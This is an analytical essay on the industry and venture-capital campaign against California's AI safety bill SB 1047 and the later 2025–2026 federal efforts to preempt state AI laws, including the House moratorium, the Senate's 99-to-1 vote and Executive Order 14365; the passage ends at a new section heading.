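The largest companies opposed the bill before the start-ups did. In June 2024 Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the large companies' trade groups had objected since Wiener introduced it in February, while partners at a16z and others in the start-up world had become vocal only in the previous month.

Wiener responded quickly. In an open letter of 20 May, he mentioned the "uptick of attention online" and said he was considering a narrower definition of the models his bill covered. He then added a requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as Transformer reported. By then the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, had also come out against the bill.

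The concession did not satisfy a16z. On 19 June, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at the firm, said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". He asked listeners to call their Assembly members and predicted that if the bill passed, other states would copy it and the dispute would become a national battle. Founders may well have felt blindsided, since few of them follow the California legislature. Y Combinator had less reason to, if Wiener is right that he approached it early.

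The firm also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a ready-made letter for visitors to send to their representatives and a claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* compared the campaign with the largest companies' positions. A legislative committee listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having "concerns", and IBM as fully opposed. No Big Tech company publicly supported the bill, although the investors had presented it as a scheme by the leading AI companies to keep out competitors. Both a16z and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI.

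Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 140 AI companies in June. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarises its four objections. The signatories argued that:

- developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models;
- the thresholds would soon become arbitrary;
- the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open models;
- the wording was so vague that judges could interpret it however they liked.

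ITPro reported that industry groups had said similar things about the European Union's AI Act. In November 2023 DigitalEurope, a trade group, warned that AI start-ups could be "regulated out of existence" under the act. The act covers many everyday uses of AI and had supporters far outside the safety movement, so trade groups would have used the start-up argument in any case.

More organisations joined the campaign against the bill in August. On 2 August, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It pointed out that more than 4,200 AI start-ups based in California had raised $159 billion since 2020, and warned that even a small migration would hurt the state's budget. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents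 start-ups in policy debates and generally works only on federal issues, wrote to Wiener the same day. By 13 August, Pirate Wires (2024) could list white papers, op-eds and open letters against the bill from the previous week alone.

In its letter, the association quoted an obsolete version of the bill. It objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and that fines would depend on the full cost of developing a model, excluding labour. The text that a16z had quoted four days earlier required only "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk and based the fines on the cost of computing power. The association represents hundreds of investment firms and could have checked the current text, so it was probably repeating arguments already in circulation. It also argued that federal rules made a state law unnecessary, especially Biden's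 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Members of Congress then gave the campaign some of its most useful support. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (Lofgren, 2024). Wiener replied on 11 August that several of her claims were inaccurate and that he had not known of her concerns until her letter arrived. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Wiener amended it the same day. House Science Committee Democrats published another letter, dated 19 August and addressed to the Speaker of the state Assembly, that credited the amendments but still objected to the bill.

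Opponents cited one another. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, said she opposed the bill partly because the representatives did, and partly because Fei-Fei Li did, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up a16z had backed. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the representatives in its letter opposing the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked Newsom for a veto, and NVCA sent its own veto request on 12 September. Opposition from California Democrats probably mattered more to a Democratic governor than anything a venture capital firm could tell him, and it let companies oppose the bill without having to defend their own interests.

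Any exact figure for the cost of the whole campaign would be a guess. Companies that lobby in California must report their payments every quarter and list the bills they tried to influence, but they do not have to divide the total among those bills. A filing by Google or Meta therefore combines spending on SB 1047 with spending on privacy, tax and labour bills. The filings also would not capture the cost of podcasts, websites and the time of a16z's partners, who did much of the persuading in public.

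Public opinion was a weak point for the opponents. Transformer cites polls in which 77 percent of Californians supported the bill, though answers about a bill few people have read depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

### Would the bill have burdened start-ups?

Wiener told the firms that only the largest laboratories would have duties, because few others would spend $100 million on training one model. In its letter, a16z replied that the threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young AI start-ups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, it said several had raised more than $100 million from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of training each model, and a company that raises $150 million spends it on staff, data and several models.

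Some start-ups did intend to train models that large. One was Elon Musk's xAI, an a16z-backed company that was not a small business.

The firm applied the wrong threshold when it wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's limit, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4. It used the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The limit for a new model was 10^26, and no publicly released model had reached it, according to Wiener's letter. All three models came from companies far larger than those that had signed Y Combinator's letter.

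The firm's argument about the future was stronger. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would pass 10^26 operations within about a year and smaller companies' models would follow, so a rule based only on operations would eventually have covered many start-ups.

The cost test keeps the bill from covering start-ups merely because computing becomes cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price halves every two years. By 2028 a start-up could train the same model for $25 million and fall outside the bill. Midha was therefore wrong to argue that the cost test had the same flaw as the operations test. His question about whether training costs included salaries, data or failed runs was fairer. The final bill resolved much of it by valuing the computing power at market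 prices.

a16z and its podcast host compared the bill with old export controls on supercomputers that would now apply to an ordinary phone or computer. Those controls measured a machine's speed, whereas the bill counted all the operations used to train a model. According to the firm's letter, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The comparison does show that fixed thresholds become outdated, and the bill allowed for that by letting a state agency revise the operations threshold from 2027. The firm objected that the agency might use this power to include start-ups, but in the final version the agency could not lower the dollar thresholds.

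a16z was right about fine-tuning, and Wiener's summary was wrong. He wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million, although he acknowledged elsewhere in the same letter that extensive fine-tuning also counted. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendments set one of $10 million, which removed most of the remaining risk to start-ups that modify other companies' models. But a16z went too far in claiming that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", since the duties fell on developers and a small modification did not make someone a developer.

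Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener was right to dispute this, because the bill's penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate falsehood. Even a16z conceded that his description was "generally correct", but it argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions, and that lawyers would therefore advise them to list every conceivable danger until the statements became useless. That was a reasonable objection, and Wiener removed the perjury penalty two weeks later.

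Wiener also understated the new liability. He told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the bill also let the Attorney General act against an imminent threat and seek court orders. It created duties, such as audits, that existing law did not. The firm's account of existing law was selective. It relied on a rule that often prevents customers with a contract from suing over purely financial losses. Victims of a biological weapon attack would have had no contract with the developer, and their losses would not have been purely financial.

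The two sides disagreed about whether the bill would reach companies outside California. Y Combinator argued that companies would escape it by leaving the state, and Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business there. Ramaswamy replied for a16z that the text contained no such provision. He also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. His two arguments are in tension, since a law that companies can escape by moving places less of a burden on other states.

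### Open models and other people's modifications

The best argument on behalf of start-ups was that the bill could hurt them even if it didn't apply to them. Many start-ups build on open models because these are cheaper than renting access to closed ones. If the bill made Meta less willing to publish its weights, those start-ups could have fewer open models to build on.

Suppose Meta spends $150 million on a model and publishes it. A stranger spends $50,000 on further training that removes the model's safeguards, then uses it in an attack that does $500 million of damage to a power grid. The stranger has spent too little to count as a developer under the bill. The Attorney General would ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care, which includes considering how easily somebody could remove the safeguards. A company in Meta's position might therefore keep its most powerful models private.

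Wiener replied to a narrower worry, writing that the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside a developer's control. According to a16z, the July text made this exception only for modified versions, not for the original model. The firm was right about the July text, and the final version covered only models that the developer controlled. Wiener also pointed to an advisory council on open models, which a16z dismissed because it could issue guidelines but not exemptions. Neither provision addresses what Meta would risk in court by publishing.

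It is less clear how much start-ups stood to lose in practice. Llama 3.1, the largest open model of the time, fell below the bill's threshold for a new model, so the bill would have affected only its more powerful successors. Start-ups made the argument against the bill sympathetic, but Meta had the most money at stake and would have been the defendant in a lawsuit. It was worth more than a trillion dollars and had Marc Andreessen on its board.

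People who worry about catastrophe would see some of this discouragement as the purpose of the bill. If a model can help somebody kill thousands of people, they would want its developer to hesitate before publishing it, because nobody can recall published weights. Midha thought such dangers were largely "science fiction" and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Better drafting could not settle this disagreement about the danger.

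His position also implies that a16z would have opposed any bill that held developers responsible for catastrophes. He said he would accept rules on high-risk uses of AI and punishment for people who misuse it. But Colorado's new law covered high-risk uses, and start-ups and venture capitalists had turned against it.

### What remained after the veto

In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner who had been one of a16z's most forceful voices against the bill, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). His firm stayed in the debate and hired Matt Perault, formerly of Facebook, to develop its AI policy. In *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Perault said that despite his long career in technology he had never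 really been close to start-ups until he took the job.

In 2025 a16z and Y Combinator backed the American Innovators Network, a new group that lobbied state legislatures on behalf of start-ups and opposed New York's RAISE Act. Of the groups the two firms supported after the veto, it is the most likely to have been created because of SB 1047. Both firms' earlier programmes had focused on federal policy, and in 2024 they learned how far a state bill could get before they noticed it. But most state AI bills in 2025 did not address catastrophic risk, and start-ups would probably soon have wanted lobbyists in state capitals even without SB 1047.

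Y Combinator returned to antitrust in April 2025 with a "Little Tech Competition Summit" in Washington, which targeted companies such as Alphabet, Apple and Meta and included federal regulators among its speakers. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* covered the event and reported that Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association denied any divide between Big Tech and Little Tech. Others used the phrase "Little Tech" for the opposite of a16z's purpose. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Outlines Bipartisan Policy Agenda to Empower "Little Tech"* describes proposals for federal and state action to reduce the dominance of the largest companies. Asad Ramzanali, who wrote the report, criticised the assumption that government inaction is the best policy.

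"Little Tech" therefore predates SB 1047. The phrase was in use by about 2022, Y Combinator had a policy chief before the bill was introduced, and a16z had announced its entry into elections and spent most of its first $50 million on crypto. The bill made AI a larger part of that programme. AI regulation was one of six complaints in a16z's agenda, which did not mention state legislatures. SB 1047 gave investors a single bill to attack, with a named author and a date for the vote, and it drew in groups like Engine that were seldom involved in state politics.

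SB 1047's effect on a16z's later spending is harder to judge. Horowitz had promised in December 2023 that all the firm's political donations would support candidates who favored technology or oppose those who did not, and he had named AI as one of the technologies. The firm would therefore probably have spent money on elections to influence AI policy eventually. It put crypto first because federal regulators were already suing crypto companies, and it had no comparable reason to spend on AI until somebody proposed rules that might pass. SB 1047 was the first such proposal that a16z treated as a serious threat, so the bill probably brought the spending forward and perhaps increased it.

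## The 2025 attempts to override state AI laws

### Thierer's "learning period"

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* on 29 May 2024, a year before Congress took up the idea. During a "learning period", neither the federal government nor the states could create a general-purpose AI regulator, require licences for AI or impose open-ended liability for it. Congress would also preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply to AI. Thierer did not say how long the period should last, and he expected exceptions for subjects that states traditionally regulate, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

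Thierer published the paper twelve days after Governor Polis signed the Colorado AI Act and eight days after the California Senate passed SB 1047. He discussed Colorado's law first and at greater length. He gave California's bill one sentence, complaining of "onerous restrictions" on frontier models, the industry's term for the most powerful ones, without naming the bill. He wrote more about the Biden administration's executive order and its directives on "algorithmic fairness".

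Thierer opposed state AI rules before Wiener introduced SB 1047. His written testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024 (Thierer 2024) cited his own article of 21 January, "State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution", published 17 days before the bill appeared. Wiener had released an outline in 2023, so Thierer may have known what was coming. But he modeled his proposal on the 1998 ban on internet taxes, and Colorado's law alone would have given him a reason to make it. The safety debate seems to have influenced mostly his tone. He complained of proposals based on "dystopian sci-fi plots", a phrase that doesn't fit Colorado's law, which is about biased hiring software.

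SB 1047 became more important to the argument as the year went on. Eight days before Newsom vetoed it, an article in The Washington Times (2024) urged Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development because this would overrule any California law that discouraged innovation nationwide. By 3 April 2025, Thierer had reversed the order of his examples. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, citing SB 1047, and that Congress should "also consider" blocking laws like Colorado's. The burden on companies does not explain this ranking, because Colorado's law had been enacted and California's bill had been vetoed. Fear that other states would copy SB 1047 might explain it, since Thierer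 noted similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited the public to suggest priorities for a federal AI Action Plan, and received more than 8,000 submissions by the mid-March deadline. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarises those that companies and advocacy groups had released.

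OpenAI (2025) put preemption first among its proposals. It complained of "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that China would benefit because states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a remedy much narrower than the complaint, under which companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security would receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its one example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

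Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive for cooperating ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". According to Fortune (2025), the company did not want new federal legislation on AI either, although it had called for it a year or two earlier. But it acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could preempt state laws, so in effect it wanted Congress to remove the states' binding rules without replacing them.

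Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes a similar passage calling for federal legislation against a state patchwork, "especially for frontier AI development". Lima-Strong reports that Google also warned against holding developers responsible when customers misuse their models, and against disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets. SB 1047 had raised both issues, though Colorado's act also required developers to hand over documentation.

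Andreessen Horowitz took a similar position without naming any state law. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that the federal government, "not individual states", must lead in regulating a national market for AI models. They said states should police harmful conduct within their borders, and they wanted lawmakers to punish harmful uses instead of regulating how companies develop models. Anjney Midha had made the same distinction between use and development for the firm during the fight over SB 1047.

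Meta did not publicise its proposals as its rivals did, but Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had seen them. Its article *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that both Meta and OpenAI used the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became widely known. This is a reason to treat the China argument in all the filings with caution. The article gives little information about which state laws Meta most wanted to be rid of.

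IBM also asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws, and another filing excerpted by Axios (2025) asked the federal government to block state laws on developing frontier models until there were national standards. By contrast, Lima-Strong's summary of Anthropic's filing doesn't mention preemption. Anthropic asked for federal methods to test models for national security risks, tighter export controls on chips and more electricity. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, asked the administration to put frontier models under the reporting rules for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

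These filings are the best evidence that catastrophic-risk bills influenced what companies wanted from Washington. Out of hundreds of state bills, OpenAI and Google singled out rules on frontier models, and OpenAI named a bill that had already failed. Companies that build frontier models can be expected to oppose rules on building them, but OpenAI and Google also sell chatbots and other products, which most state bills concerned, and neither asked as plainly for relief from those bills. They may have thought it unwise to do so in public, since asking Congress to override state laws on deepfake pornography, for example, would bring bad press.

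### A ban on almost everything

On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Commerce Committee, held a hearing where Sam Altman testified that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very hard. Cruz asked the witnesses about a moratorium. That Sunday night the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the Republicans' budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium within a plan to upgrade the Commerce Department's computers. Thierer praised the text as "an ambitious approach" but said he had not written any of it, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

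The committee approved its part of the bill on 14 May, and the whole House passed the bill eight days later by a single vote, 215 to 214. Under the moratorium, no state, city or county could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology, as the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes it:

- an AI model, which meant software that uses AI techniques to turn inputs into outputs;
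- an AI system, which meant any data system, hardware or tool that uses AI, even in part;
- an automated decision system, which meant any process based on AI, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision.

The third definition would have reached a tenant-screening program that scored applicants with ordinary statistics.

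States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI, and laws that simplified permits or zoning in a way that helped people adopt it. They could have charged reasonable fees that covered costs, if they charged the same for comparable non-AI systems. Most importantly, they could have kept requirements on design, performance, data or liability that federal law imposed, or that applied in the same way to non-AI systems with a similar function.

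Under the moratorium, a state could still have enforced a ban on housing discrimination against a landlord who used an AI screening program, because the ban also applies to landlords who don't use AI. The moratorium would probably have blocked a requirement that landlords tell applicants when AI had scored them. It would also have blocked New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which required safety protocols only from AI developers.

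Even the moratorium's defenders were inconsistent about where this line fell. Frazier and Thierer advised states that wanted to stop discrimination in lending to strengthen their general laws "for all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also listed those systems, and Thierer wrote in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that it would "rightly limit" states that tried "backdoor AI regulation" through new rules on them. Courts usually presume that Congress doesn't mean to displace state law unless it clearly says so, so they might have read the text more narrowly than either article did.

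Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, supported a moratorium on laws that constrain developers but thought the House had gone much too far. Most state AI laws, he wrote, restrict how people use the technology, such as the bans on deepfakes in political campaigns in New Hampshire and Alabama and on AI-generated revenge pornography in Indiana and North Carolina. He compared them to speed limits, which don't tell car companies what to build. Lichfield also claimed that Thierer's original idea covered only developers. That makes Thierer sound more moderate than he was, since his leading example in 2024 was Colorado's act, which also bound employers and landlords.

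Members of the committee objected both to California's approach to regulation and to state-by-state rules in general. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said in March that the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". He could have meant SB 1047, California's privacy law or the thirty-odd AI bills then pending in Sacramento. Jay Obernolte, the House Republican who led on AI, objected to 50 sets of state rules of any kind. In testimony to the same committee, Thierer warned of a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local mandates.

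Putting the moratorium in a budget bill also made it difficult for Republican leaders to offer anything in exchange for the state laws they wanted to remove. The Senate can pass such a bill with 51 votes instead of the 60 usually needed to end debate, which let them avoid relying on Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. A ban alone was already hard to defend under this rule, and a federal safety standard to replace the state laws would have been even harder to defend.

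### The Senate and the 99 to 1 vote

In June Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme had about $42 billion to help states build internet connections in poorly served areas. Under Cruz's draft, a state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Attaching the ban to spending gave it a budgetary effect, which improved its chances under the Byrd rule. After objections from senators and further talks with the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million of new broadband money. States could then have refused the new money and kept their laws, although opponents feared that the wording still put states' existing grants at risk.

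Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the opponents Cruz had to win over. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices, and she had spent years on a bill to protect children online. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

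This condition weakened the exemption. A law written specifically to stop AI from imitating singers nearly always burdens AI more than other technology, so a company could have argued that the exemption didn't protect the laws it listed. Child safety groups and Democrats attacked the deal, and Blackburn withdrew from it the next day. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted for it once he knew he had lost, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

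The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, since senators had little reason to support a measure that was certain to fail. But Republicans had been abandoning it for weeks. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said she would have voted no had she known that the moratorium was in it. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies, promised to help remove it. Besides the seventeen Republican governors who had signed a letter against it, forty state attorneys general from both parties and more than 140 organisations, including universities and unions, had written to Congress in May to oppose it.

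Some free-market conservatives also opposed overriding state AI laws. In *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, Pye (2025) wrote that he would find preemption easier to understand if Congress were moving toward some framework for accountability. Instead, he argued, Cruz and Obernolte would restrain state legislatures, the only bodies then putting any check on the industry. Pye runs a libertarian policy organization and was previously a vice president of FreedomWorks, a conservative campaign group, so he is an unlikely ally for safety advocates.

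Safety advocates campaigned against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt in a June newspaper article, proposing a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. But the Republicans who decided the matter talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights. Greene came closest to the safety movement's concerns when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The moratorium was so broad that it drew opposition from people who had no opinion on SB 1047, such as Nashville songwriters, who would not have worried about a ban confined to frontier models.

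The attempts also went against precedent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that most major preemption laws have had support from both parties. They usually pass when industry fears the growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Frazier and Thierer cited three exceptions. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the 1998 ban on internet taxes removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, and in 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' prices and routes while it was deregulating the airlines itself. But those laws dealt with prices, taxes and market entry, and it is harder to persuade voters that Congress should remove a protection against harm and replace it later.

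### The defence bill

The next attempt came in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy. Lawmakers often try to attach other measures to this bill because Congress has passed it every year for decades. On 18 November Trump publicly called for one federal standard and suggested putting it in the defence bill. Leading the Future began its $10 million campaign for a national framework that month.

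The defence bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, which had been one of the moratorium's problems. But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats would not give up state laws without strong federal rules in return. Hawley and several Republican governors objected again. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the place for preemption and said Republicans would look for another.

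Leaders negotiated in private and published no agreed text, so this attempt offers little evidence of which state laws they had in mind. Other events that autumn suggest they were thinking about catastrophic risk. In September, a House subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", where Adam Thierer urged Congress to act promptly (Thierer, 2025). California enacted SB 53 the same month.

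### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress, announcing on social media the Monday after Scalise's concession that he would issue a "ONE RULE" executive order. National Law Review soon pointed out that OpenAI had told the White House in March that preemption would require an act of Congress. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made three complaints about state laws: they create a patchwork of 50 regimes that is especially hard on start-ups, they increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into models, and they sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. His only example was Colorado's act, which he said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. He did not mention SB 53, the RAISE Act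 or catastrophic risk.

The order gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should consider.
- States on the list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they have paid for building connections, as far as federal law allows.
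- Other agencies had to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's not having such a law, or agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

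The funding condition revived Cruz's idea without going through Congress. This makes it legally weaker, since states can argue that a president may not add conditions to money Congress has already appropriated. It may still work, because a governor who needs the money for rural internet has a reason to stay off the list even if the state would probably win in court two years later.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the government's own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium, but the order does not apply them to the lawsuits or the funding condition.

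### Which laws the texts blame

The order required the Commerce Department to identify, at a minimum, state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, which is how Trump described Colorado's law, and laws that compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in ways that would violate the Constitution. SB 53 is largely a disclosure and reporting law, and so is much of the RAISE Act. The order's instruction to the Federal Communications Commission concerns the same kind of rule. But other state laws also require disclosure, including the California training-data law that xAI was fighting in court, so the wording does not prove that the order targeted catastrophic-risk laws.

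A draft of the order that leaked in November criticised SB 53 alongside Colorado's act as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe, and it blamed state laws on people who used fear to achieve regulatory capture. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing a month earlier. Trump signed a version without either passage. The leak is good evidence that somebody in the administration thought the safety movement had instigated state regulation, and the final text suggests that somebody else thought Colorado's act made a better public argument. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, wanted a federal framework to distinguish "Colorado-style ideological mandates" from protections such as child safety and transparency. By that standard, SB 53 would be closer to the protections.

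The other texts mostly complained about the number of AI bills. Thierer counted 743 in all of 2024 and more than 900 by the end of March 2025. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) counted a thousand by 9 May, or almost eight a day. Their examples came from a much smaller set. The table lists the state measures that six of the main texts named as problems.

| Text | State measures named as problems | Catastrophic-risk bills among them |
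|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, May 2024 | Colorado AI Act; California's frontier-model bill | 1 of 2 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | SB 1047 | 1 of 1 |
| Thierer, April 2025 | SB 1047; similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts; Colorado AI Act | 4 of 5 |
| Kevin Frazier in the magazine Reason, as quoted by Lichfield, May 2025 | California bill on certifying AI models; Rhode Island bill on developers' liability; New York's RAISE Act | 1 of 3 |
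| Frazier and Thierer, June 2025 | RAISE Act; Illinois safety bill | 2 of 2 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Colorado AI Act | 0 of 1 |

Catastrophic-risk bills account for nine of the fourteen mentions, or 64 percent. They were a tiny share of the bills that legislators introduced. Nobody seems to have published an exact count, but Thierer named three pending ones in April 2025, about 0.3 percent of the 900 bills he counted. Even if he named only one in ten, the share was about 3 percent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 state AI bills that passed in 2025, of which SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make up 1.5 percent.

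The gap between 64 percent and 3 percent supports the view that the safety movement's bills alarmed advocates of preemption far more than their number would suggest, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Thierer or Frazier wrote four of the six texts, so the table mostly reflects the judgement of two men. The other two texts split evenly, with OpenAI naming SB 1047 and Trump naming Colorado's act. Second, a writer arguing that state laws threaten a national industry will choose the bills that reach furthest across state lines. Those include rules on how a company builds its models, whether or not they mention catastrophe, but are unlikely to include laws like Indiana's on revenge pornography.

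The texts also differ in how much they depended on the catastrophic-risk bills. Without those bills, OpenAI would have lost its only example and most of its reason for seeking relief for frontier models, and Google's request would have lost much of its subject. Thierer's 2024 paper would have lost one sentence and kept Colorado, the Biden administration and the 700 proposals. The House could have passed the moratorium word for word, and Trump could have signed the same order, although its disclosure clauses would have covered fewer laws.

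Companies and legislators therefore seem to have wanted different things. The March filings by OpenAI and Google look like a response to SB 1047 and similar bills. The moratorium two months later looks like a general attack on state regulation by Republicans who objected about equally to California's rules, Colorado's rules and the burden of complying with 50 sets of them. The companies had no reason to reject the broader measure, but it united governors, musicians, child safety groups and attorneys general from both parties against preemption. A narrower bill might have left safety advocates with far fewer allies.

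## Preemption in 2026 and the federal frontier bill

In 2025 Congress twice declined to override state AI laws without replacing them. In 2026 the Trump administration kept looking for ways around Congress, while a Republican and a Democrat in the House worked on a compromise in which federal law would impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models and states would stop imposing their own.

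### The March framework and the Federal Trade Commission

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, apparently the proposal that Executive Order 14365 had told Trump's advisers to write. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite a legal challenge, Broadband Breakfast reported. The framework changed no law, but it indicated what kind of bill Trump might sign.

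The administration had already opposed a catastrophic-risk bill in Utah, House Bill 286, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

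On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which the executive order had also requested. The proposal described a law like Colorado's since-replaced AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption can arise from a conflict between state and federal law, without a preemption clause from Congress. The federal law here is the ban on deceptive business practices, and the argument is that a state makes companies deceive their customers when it makes them alter accurate outputs.

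The argument has a gap. A lender could adjust its software because the software rejects too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group, and tell applicants about the change. The lender would have deceived nobody, so it could obey both laws.

EPIC raised a more basic objection in its comments of 31 July: "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." Congress can authorize an agency to make binding rules that override state law, but a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law it enforces. Judges decide for themselves whether a state law conflicts with federal law. The Justice Department could still cite the statement in its lawsuits against states. But even a judge who accepted the statement's theory would have little reason to apply it to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a developer that publishes a safety plan is not deceiving anyone. Overriding those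 laws would probably take an act of Congress.

### The June draft

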